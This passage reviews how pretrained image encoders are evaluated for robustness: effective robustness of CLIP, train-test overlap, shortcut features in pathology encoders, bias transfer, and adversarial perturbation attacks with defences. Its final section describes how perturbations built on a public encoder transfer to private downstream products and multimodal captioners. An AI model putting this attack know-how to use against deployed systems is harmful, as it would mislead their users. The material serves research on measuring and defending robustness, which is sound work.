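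One study compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to do badly on a reference set that is unlike its training data, so the line used to predict shifted accuracy from reference accuracy gives a low prediction, which the model easily exceeds.

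Their remedy was to predict accuracy under shift from two reference sets at once, one for each source of training data:

*logit(β(x, y)) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b*

Fitting a plane instead of a line removes most of CLIP's advantage. For models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. For the YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The predictions also improved. In the LAION comparison, the typical error on ImageNet-R fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

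Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers. This is right under their definition of robustness, but CLIP still recognises far more sketches than an ImageNet classifier does. A test set drawn from LAION probably also contains some drawings, so controlling for accuracy on it may subtract part of the benefit of training on drawings. Whether to subtract that benefit depends on the purpose. An adopter who needs to classify drawings benefits from the accuracy whatever its source, but a developer who wants to know how the model will handle an untested kind of image can't assume that success on drawings will carry over.

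The method also requires the tester to know what data each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. It assumes that the two reference sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted data.

### Were the unseen styles in the training set?

Sketches and paintings were new to the models first tested on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, because those models were trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web pages has already seen many sketches and paintings.

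Duplicates are the most obvious form of overlap between training and test data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

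To test how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on training images that closely resemble the test sketches, researchers retrained it on a 200-million-image version of LAION plus ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, by cosine similarity between embeddings, and removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would get about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's lead.

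This result was weaker evidence for CLIP's robustness than it first appeared, because the model could still learn the style of the test images. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave thousands of sketches of other things in the training data.

The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed renditions of every kind from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest of LAION. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. At least 6.4% of the earlier experiment's pruned training set were renditions. The researchers also found photographs in several rendition test sets and removed them.

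They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images at a time, with these results on the cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. A random LAION sample differs from the natural set in more than its renditions, but the last row shows that adding renditions back to the natural set was enough to recover the loss. On most rendition tests, the natural-only model's accuracy stayed near 0.4 times that of the random-sample model at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images. It is therefore plausible, though not certain, that the result holds for models trained on billions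 of images.

The experiment shows that high scores on sketches and renditions are poor evidence that a model can handle new styles. Training on natural images helped somewhat with renditions, but training on renditions helped far more. On shifts between photographs, such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, the natural-only model was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION, so the experiment doesn't show that web-scale training helps only with things the model has already seen.

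### A test built to be unfamiliar

The same problem affects synthetic tests. Blurred and heavily compressed pictures are everywhere on the web, so ImageNet-C no longer contains much that a web-trained model hasn't met. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, responded with six distortions that they designed to be rare online:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of a matching colour.
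- Vertical lines redraws it in short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing gets about 6%. Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened laboratory. These are some of the average accuracies, in per cent:

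| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Luminance | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 55.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
| BEiT v2 Large | 52.4 | 63.2 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 11.8 | 70.2 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |

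The best models, including the large vision transformers EVA-G and BEiT, beat the best person on average, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of real progress in handling unexpected input. But at the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object, so a model that still answers correctly may be relying on the background.

On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. However, the measure uses a CLIP encoder's own features, and photomosaics and glitch art do exist online, so it is safer to call LAION-C's distortions rare in LAION than absent from it. LAION-C's advantage will also shrink if its test images end up in later training sets.

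LAION-C is also a synthetic test, and a model that handles star-shaped clutter may not handle photographs from another country. Developers had also already fine-tuned the web-trained encoders on ImageNet, so these scores are not for untouched base models. A tester can use LAION-C to check whether a model handles something new, but testing for the changes a product is likely to encounter still requires natural data.

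### What a check has to report

The older habits are still common. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) treats ImageNet as in-distribution for CLIP and counts ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports gains of 0.7 to 1.7 points over its strongest competitor on four of the old test sets, and concludes that its method's robustness extends to natural shifts. Such comparisons can be fair if every method starts from the same encoder, because the overlap is then the same for all, but they are weak evidence about shifts the encoder has never seen.

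A developer should report how much the test data overlap with the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that searching for near-duplicates can miss millions of images in the same style, so the developer should also estimate how common each tested style is in the training data. An adopter without access to the training data can reduce the risk of overlap by testing on pictures that were never online, such as its own unpublished scans, although the training set may still contain similar pictures.

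When candidate models learned from different data, measuring effective robustness requires more than one reference set, ideally one resembling each model's training data. If a model's training data is unknown, it is better to report its accuracy on the standard and shifted data than a single effective robustness figure, which might change sign with another reference set.

The check should also give a result for each shift, because an average can hide large differences between shifts. Shi and colleagues found that publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 1.3 points with two reference sets, but the figure was 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and between −1.4 and 0.4 on the other three shifts. *CLIMP* (2026) introduced an encoder with the best average over five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points ahead of the best transformer, but that transformer did better on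 ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. *Quality Not Quantity* compared six sources of pretraining data for CLIP and found that none was best on every shift. In LAION-C, BEiT v2 Large averages 47.7% but is close to chance when shapes cover the picture, which matters to an adopter whose cameras often have something in front of the lens.

All these measurements come from image models. Language models train on web text, which is full of misspellings and dialect, so the same doubts about overlap ought to apply to a test made of either. But measuring effective robustness also requires a shift on which ordinary models fall along a line, and Shi and colleagues left extending their method to language for later work.

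## Shortcuts and irrelevant features in pretrained representations

A model's effective robustness doesn't show which input features the model relies on. A classifier may do well on slides from a dozen hospitals because it recognises tumours, or because it recognises the hospitals and has learned which of them send in the most tumour slides. Only a classifier that recognises tumours is likely to work on slides from a new hospital.

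A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not when the model is used. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training photographs. The classifier is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so in a clinic the ink wouldn't be there yet. A test set drawn at random from the same photographs would not reveal the problem, because ink predicts cancer there too.

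### Equal scores from different features

In the ink example, a classifier that ignored the shortcut would have scored lower. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many shortcuts arise even when ignoring them would not lower the score. Suppose every cancerous slide in a dataset came from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier could get the same score by using the shape of the cells, the colour of hospital A's stain, or a mixture of the two. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with similar test performance from the same data and architecture. Which model it produces then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets things like the starting weights.

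Fifty copies of a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with only the seed changed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten fine-tuned copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but the extra variation was larger than such a small sample would easily explain (p = 0.007).

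The language experiment is more relevant to base models because it also varied the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences that mention a profession and another person, where the wording makes the right answer clear but a model might rely on the pronoun's gender. The correlation between a model's gender preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy on the ordinary test. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so some of the difference came from pretraining.

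A good average score can't rule out shortcuts, and neither can a good result from another model trained with the same recipe. A developer has to test the weights it plans to release.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

The most thorough evidence on shortcuts in foundation models comes from pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Laboratories slice, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and encoders learn from millions of small patches of these scans. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that self-supervised learning rewards an encoder for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, including stain colour as well as cell shape.

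de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. It was much worse at the type of cancer, with 83% for an encoder called Phikon-v2 and 71% for one called UNI.

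An encoder can contain information about the hospital without doing any harm, as long as later classifiers don't use it. De Jong and colleagues therefore also measured whether the hospital or the disease does more to determine which patches are close together. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and computed

*early index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre*

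with both counts added up over all patches. The later version belongs to PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). It uses only two kinds of neighbour. SO neighbours have the same tissue class but come from another hospital, and OS neighbours have another class but come from the same hospital. The formula, again with counts added up over all patches, is

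*robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)*

Suppose a tester looks at the five nearest neighbours of two patches, a tumour patch from hospital A and a normal patch from hospital B, and counts:

| Neighbour's tissue class | Neighbour's hospital | Tumour patch, hospital A | Normal patch, hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Other (SO) | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Same (OS) | 1 | 2 |
| Same | Same | 1 | 3 |
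| Other | Other | 1 | 0 |

There are two SO and three OS neighbours, so the robustness index is 2/5, or 0.4. Six neighbours share the patch's class and seven share its hospital, so the early index is 6/7, or about 0.86. Both scores mean that the hospital has slightly more influence than the tissue, but the balance point is 0.5 for the robustness index and 1 for the early index, which also has no upper limit. The four neighbours that match in both respects count in both the numerator and the denominator of the early index, which pulls it towards 1. The robustness index leaves them out because their closeness could be due to either the tissue or the hospital.

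The two scales are easy to confuse because both papers call their measure the robustness index. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on the early index, the lowest of the ten encoders, but 0.74 on the PathoROB scale would mean that tissue dominates. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports a PathoROB average of 0.47 for Phikon-v2. Virchow2, the only one of the ten to score above 1 on the early index, scored 1.2 there and 0.86 on PathoROB.

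### The errors that follow

De Jong and colleagues traced classification errors to the medical centre that a patch came from. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours caused each error. For the two cancers with patches from all five centres, about 20% of the neighbours behind an error would be expected to come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. A linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre, even though it could in principle have learned to ignore the centre.

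Kömen and colleagues extended the tests to 20 encoders and about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, all 20 encoders had robustness deficits, and the hospital a patch came from could be identified from its embedding with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

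*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. These figures come from a version that preceded the journal article. The correlation is fairly strong but doesn't establish that more data would fix the problem, because encoders with more training data are often larger and their data may come from more hospitals. Phikon-v2 was trained on 460 million patches and its predecessor Phikon on 40 million, yet Phikon-v2 scored lower on the early index and about the same on PathoROB.

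### What the robustness index leaves out

An encoder's robustness index may be based on only a small part of the test set. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches labelled as tumour or normal, PathoROB uses 11 neighbours per patch. Grisi and colleagues found that the first SO or OS neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest, so most patches had none among their first 11 and didn't contribute to the score. For UNI, 9.6% of the patches contributed, and for no encoder did more than 46% contribute. The contributing patches also differ between encoders, so a difference between two scores may partly reflect the difference in patches.

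Their alternative gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, *d_SO*, and to the five nearest OS patches, *d_OS*, however far away they are:

*margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)*

A positive margin means that tissue of the same class from other hospitals is closer to a sample than different tissue from the same hospital. For example, if these distances are 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.2. On Camelyon, the best median margin of any encoder was also 0.2, and the worst was −0.44.

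The new measure ranks encoders almost the same way as the index (rank correlation 0.95 on Camelyon), so the index is still a reasonable guide to which encoder is better overall. The margins add information about which patches an encoder is likely to fail on. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median margin of 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 22% with CONCH. Every encoder had some patches where the hospital dominated.

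Grisi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was worse than all 20 at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue. An encoder can thus score higher on robustness than one that captures more about the disease. Similarly, an encoder that gives every image nearly the same embedding scores well on stability.

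An encoder that captures irrelevant information can still perform best on the target task. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient. The slide a patch came from was easiest to identify using HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, with 90% accuracy. HistoEncoder was also the best at grading cancer on a slide left out of training, with 60% accuracy against 47% to 52% for the others. Nine slides are very few, but the result is a reason not to reject an encoder just because it contains irrelevant information.

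The index and the margin also require someone to name the suspected shortcut and label it in the test data. An encoder could score well when tested for reliance on the hospital and still rely on another feature that nobody recorded.

### Whether the defects survive adaptation

If the encoder stays frozen, a shortcut in the embeddings remains available to every classifier trained on them. How much it harms performance depends on the downstream data. Using a procedure from PathoROB, Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on datasets in which hospital and tissue class were at first unrelated, then increasingly correlated, until one fully predicted the other. Encoders with higher median margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation between margin and retained performance of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on other hospitals. The PathoROB index predicted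 results on the training hospitals about as well as the margin did. This is stronger evidence of predictive validity than most checks before adaptation have, but it covers only frozen encoders and one kind of shortcut.

A shortcut learned in pretraining can persist after a model is adapted to a balanced dataset. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a ResNet-18 classifier on the labeled images, and adapted it to other tasks whose training images had no squares. Adding a square to test images caused more errors in the adapted models than in models pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. This happened whether they adapted only the last layer or all the weights, although the effect was smaller when they adapted all the weights.

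Their explanation starts from a simple linear classifier with weights *w*, which gives an input *x* the score *w·x*. In each step of training on an example *xᵢ* with label *yᵢ*, the weights change by

*−η (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ*

where η is the learning rate and σ turns the score into a probability. The change is always a multiple of the example itself. Let *v* be the direction that represents the yellow square. If no downstream example contains any of it, then *v·xᵢ* = 0 for all of them, and *w·v* keeps its pretrained value however long the training lasts. Clean data don't teach the classifier to ignore the square, because they contain no squares to ignore.

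The same thing happened with more natural features. Salman and colleagues trained a model to tell dogs from cats on pictures where people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the model was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present. They also found shortcuts that nobody had planted. An ordinary ImageNet model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reacted to a yellow circle, but a model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls, a category CIFAR-10 lacks.

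Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, examined whether social biases pass from pretrained language models to the systems built on them. They found that biased associations in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in downstream bias. Reducing bias in the pretrained model might not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, so they considered improving the fine-tuning data more promising.

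These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the downstream data differ. In most of Salman and colleagues' experiments, the downstream data contained no information about the shortcut, so nothing in fine-tuning counteracted the pretrained bias. When they added yellow squares at random to downstream images of every class, full fine-tuning removed the bias. For social biases, downstream text about people usually contains associations of its own, which can outweigh those learned in pretraining.

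Better fine-tuning data do not always remove a bias, however. The random squares did not remove the bias completely when the encoder was frozen. Salman and colleagues retrained the last layer of a classifier that judged age from faces, using equal numbers of old and young men and women, but it still associated men with old age. In language models, Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to how often terms occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective if the model had been pretrained. But in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected biases that image models had inherited from pretraining, often with little effect on performance.

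The method of adaptation therefore matters as much as the data. Pathology is one of the harder cases because users commonly keep the encoder frozen, but some variety in the training slides may still help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

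### Repairing the encoder

The easiest repairs don't change the encoder's weights. Kömen and colleagues adjusted the images' colours to a common standard and corrected the embeddings for differences between hospitals. Even together, these methods reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. De Jong and colleagues had expected something like this because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so information about the hospital overlaps with information about disease, and removing one without damaging the other is hard.

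In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported fine-tuning ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every encoder improved. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches clustered by medical centre, regardless of whether the tissue was cancerous. Afterwards they clustered by whether the tissue was cancerous, regardless of centre, even though the fine-tuning data included none of those centres.

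The repaired encoders were usually better at other tasks too. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues report an improvement with no observed trade-off, which is true of the averages but not of every encoder. H0-mini got slightly worse on a benchmark of patch-level tasks, and UNI2-h, a successor to UNI, lost 0.8 points in linear probing. They published two of the repaired encoders but not the method, so nobody else can apply the repair to a new encoder.

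A paper from November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, does describe its method, which is called SPECTRA. It relies on a public dataset in which researchers stained slices of the same tissue samples in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. They then aligned the 91 resulting images, so that a program can find the same spot in all of them. SPECTRA trains LoRA matrices with a contrastive loss:

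1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and the same 900 spots in both.
2. For each spot in the first image, move its embedding closer to that of the same spot in the second.
3. Push it away from the other 899 spots in the second image.

All 900 candidates in the second image share the same stain and scanner, so the encoder has to use the tissue to identify the correct candidate. The LoRA matrices have fewer than 5% as many weights as the encoder, and training them requires no diagnostic labels.

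Both teams repaired five of the same encoders, with similar effects on the average PathoROB index:

| Encoder | Filiot and colleagues, before and after | SPECTRA, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47, 0.81 | 0.47, 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76, 0.91 | 0.76, 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.91 |

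The SPECTRA figures are slightly too favorable because its developers used the index to decide which version of each encoder to keep. The other benchmarks are fairer evidence because they were not used for that choice. Average performance at predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides rose for all seven encoders in the study, although one encoder's gain in gene prediction was within the variation between training runs.

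The drawbacks were also clearer than in July. Calibration, how well a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right, got worse for four of the seven encoders. This could matter in a clinic even when accuracy improves, since a doctor may act differently on a probability of 90% than on one of 60%.

Accuracy also fell on patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. Across seven encoders and three classification methods, it fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each code for the source of a tissue sample belongs to one institution and one type of cancer, so an encoder that recognises the source can identify the cancer type. The experiments don't show whether the repaired encoders lost points because they stopped using this shortcut or because the repair removed useful information about the tissue. An adopter could find out by comparing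 the original and repaired encoders on the same cancers from hospitals outside TCGA. If the repair only removed a shortcut, the repaired encoder should do at least as well there.

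## Adversarial inputs to a pretrained encoder

An attacker picks the alteration to an image that does the most harm, whereas stains, scanners and blur alter it without regard to the model that will process it. An encoder that stays accurate under ordinary noise can therefore fail completely under attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet by only 2.4 points. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed each colour value by at most 2 steps on the 0–255 scale, which a person can't see, and the same encoder's accuracy fell from 74.9% to zero.

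### The worst case without labels

When a model already has a task, the tester looks for the small change that most increases the classifier's loss on the correct label. A base encoder has no classifier and no correct label, so the tester looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest. For an encoder *f*, an image *x* and a size limit *ε*,

*worst-case movement = the largest d(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε*

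Here *d* is a distance between embeddings, and ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, so no value may change by more than *ε*. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) builds a set of tests on this idea.

Testers can't try every possible *δ*, so they use the encoder's gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would move the embedding further. A program adjusts all the values at once by a small step in those directions, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. This usually finds a change that moves the embedding a long way, but another change within the limit may move it further.

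Random noise is a much easier test than an adversarial change of the same size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* colour values, and every weight has the same size *a*. The worst change moves each value by *ε* in the direction that raises the score, for a total of *εan*. If each value moves up or down by *ε* at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is *εa√n*. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the worst change moves the score about 388 times as far as the noise typically does. Real encoders aren't linear, but the same cancellation helps explain why they tolerate noise so much better than attacks.

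Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared how far a small adversarial change moves an image's embedding with the distances between embeddings of unrelated images. They tested six self-supervised encoders and a ResNet-50 trained with labels, limiting the change to 0.05 of the colour range (about 13/255). After 50 steps of search, the median movement for each of the seven encoders was larger than about 99.9% of the distances between unrelated images.

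The results depended heavily on the number of search steps. After 5 steps, the PixPro encoder was at the 14th percentile and AMDIM was at the 81st. After 10 steps, PixPro was at the 86th. A tester who stopped at 5 steps would have concluded that PixPro was far more robust than the others, when it only took more steps to attack.

The ranking of encoders also depends on the measure, and no encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM was the worst on one test, which counts how often an attacked image lands closer to a random other image than to its own original. But it was the best on another, which counts how often an altered copy of image A lands closer to image B than an altered copy of B does.

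### From a public encoder to a private product

An attacker who can download an encoder may be able to fool products built on it without having access to them. If the attacker alters a picture of a cat until its embedding is close to that of a dog picture, a classifier on the frozen encoder will probably label it "dog", even if the classifier's own weights are secret. Unlike a hidden trigger, this attack doesn't require tampering with the encoder's training.

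Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested adversarial images on a linear probe that used the MoCo v2 encoder to tell cats from dogs. They made the images without using the probe. The images fooled the probe 34% of the time with the shortest search and 76% with the longest.

An attack on one model can also work on another that shares its encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both write captions for images, have different language models but the same frozen CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues measured their captions with CIDEr, a score for similarity to captions that people wrote. LLaVA scored 115.5 on ordinary photographs but 25.5 on photographs altered to fool OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on photographs altered to fool LLaVA.

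Fine-tuning often doesn't protect a product from attacks developed on the public encoder, even though the attacker's copy no longer matches the one in use. Ban and Dong gave an early demonstration of this in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). They used only a public encoder and ImageNet pictures to make a single perturbation that could be added to any image, again with a limit of 0.05. When they added it to the test images of models fine-tuned on ten classification tasks, the average error rate was 72.2% for a ResNet-101, 77.8% for a ResNet-50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer.

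These error rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway, and Ban and Dong reported the best of four versions of each perturbation. The averages also combine very different results. With the ResNet-101, the error rate was 95.0% on pictures of pets but only 11.4% on house numbers, so not every product inherits the encoder's weakness.

Ban and Dong designed a perturbation to target the encoder's early layers, which respond to edges and textures and change least during fine-tuning. This made the perturbation look weak before adaptation. A simple version caused errors on 37% of ImageNet images and 67% of downstream images, while another method caused errors on 95% and 59%, respectively. A developer who ranked the two attacks by their effect on ImageNet would have underestimated the one that did more damage after fine-tuning.

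Longer fine-tuning didn't improve robustness either. On STL10, a ten-category image dataset, continuing from epoch 5 to epoch 19 raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points, but accuracy on perturbed images fell from 55.0% to 29.0%.

Later work extended the threat to more kinds of adaptation. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that its attacks still worked after full fine-tuning and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) covered vision transformers adapted by full fine-tuning or by methods that train few weights, on classification, object detection and segmentation tasks. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), an attacker with only the public encoder's weights can do about as well as one who also knows how the target was tuned. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (May 2026) set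 a harder goal, counting an attack as successful only if the product gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

### Making the encoder more robust

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for a change to the training image that increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed image. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applied this to self-supervised pretraining, then either froze the encoder or fine-tuned it for the task.

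Petrov and Kwiatkowska gave MoCo v2 a short extra run of adversarial training without labels. The most robust of their three versions used MoCo v2's own contrastive loss. Its median worst-case movement fell from the 99.9th percentile to the 3rd, while the clean accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet fell from 67% to 57%. But this barely protected the classifier for cats and dogs, where the attack with the longest search still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 76% before. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the altered pictures had more visible distortions, which a person might catch, and expect adversarial training throughout pretraining to help more.

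Robust CLIP instead starts from a finished encoder and tries to keep its embeddings unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to minimise

*loss = the largest ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² over all changes δ within the limit*

where *f₀* is the original encoder and *f* is the new one. A loss of zero would mean that every altered image had the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. Clean images would keep their old embeddings too, so a product could switch to the new encoder without retraining. The fine-tuning needed no labels and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

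An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, which can distort its embeddings of anything outside ImageNet's categories. The table compares the methods on 13 other classification datasets and on LLaVA's answers to questions about images. Figures are accuracies in per cent. The attacks had full access to the model under test.

| Encoder, with the limit used in training | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, attack at 2/255 | 13 datasets, attack at 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attack at 4/255 |
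| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| Robust CLIP, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| Robust CLIP, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

Robust CLIP keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA for similar robustness, but the amount it loses varies between datasets. On satellite images, training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. On a dataset of tumour and normal tissue, the same version scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. Guessing between two classes would also give about 50%, so these matching scores are not evidence of robustness. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) tries to improve on both methods by guiding the training with better text, whereas Robust CLIP uses no text.

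*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combines three encoders. The adopter fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked images and trains the third on its own clean data. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system gives more weight to the more confident predictions. The encoder trained on clean data should be more confident about clean images, and the other two about attacked ones.

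Lei and colleagues tested whether the protection carries over to new tasks by doing the adversarial fine-tuning once, on CIFAR-10, and then training only new classifiers. The accuracies are averages, in per cent, over 11 encoders with different pretraining methods. The attack limit was 10/255.

| New task | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
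| STL10 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Animals | 88.5 | 92.1 | 54.2 | 73.9 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 | 83.3 | 17.2 | 55.0 |
| House numbers | 66.4 | 77.1 | 13.1 | 59.5 |

Adversarial fine-tuning on the new task's images worked better for some tasks, raising accuracy on attacked images of house numbers to 87.0%. An earlier defence, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), requires separate tuning for each task. In Lei and colleagues' comparison on STL10, it reached 68.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% on attacked ones, while their defence reached 82.1% and 73.3%.

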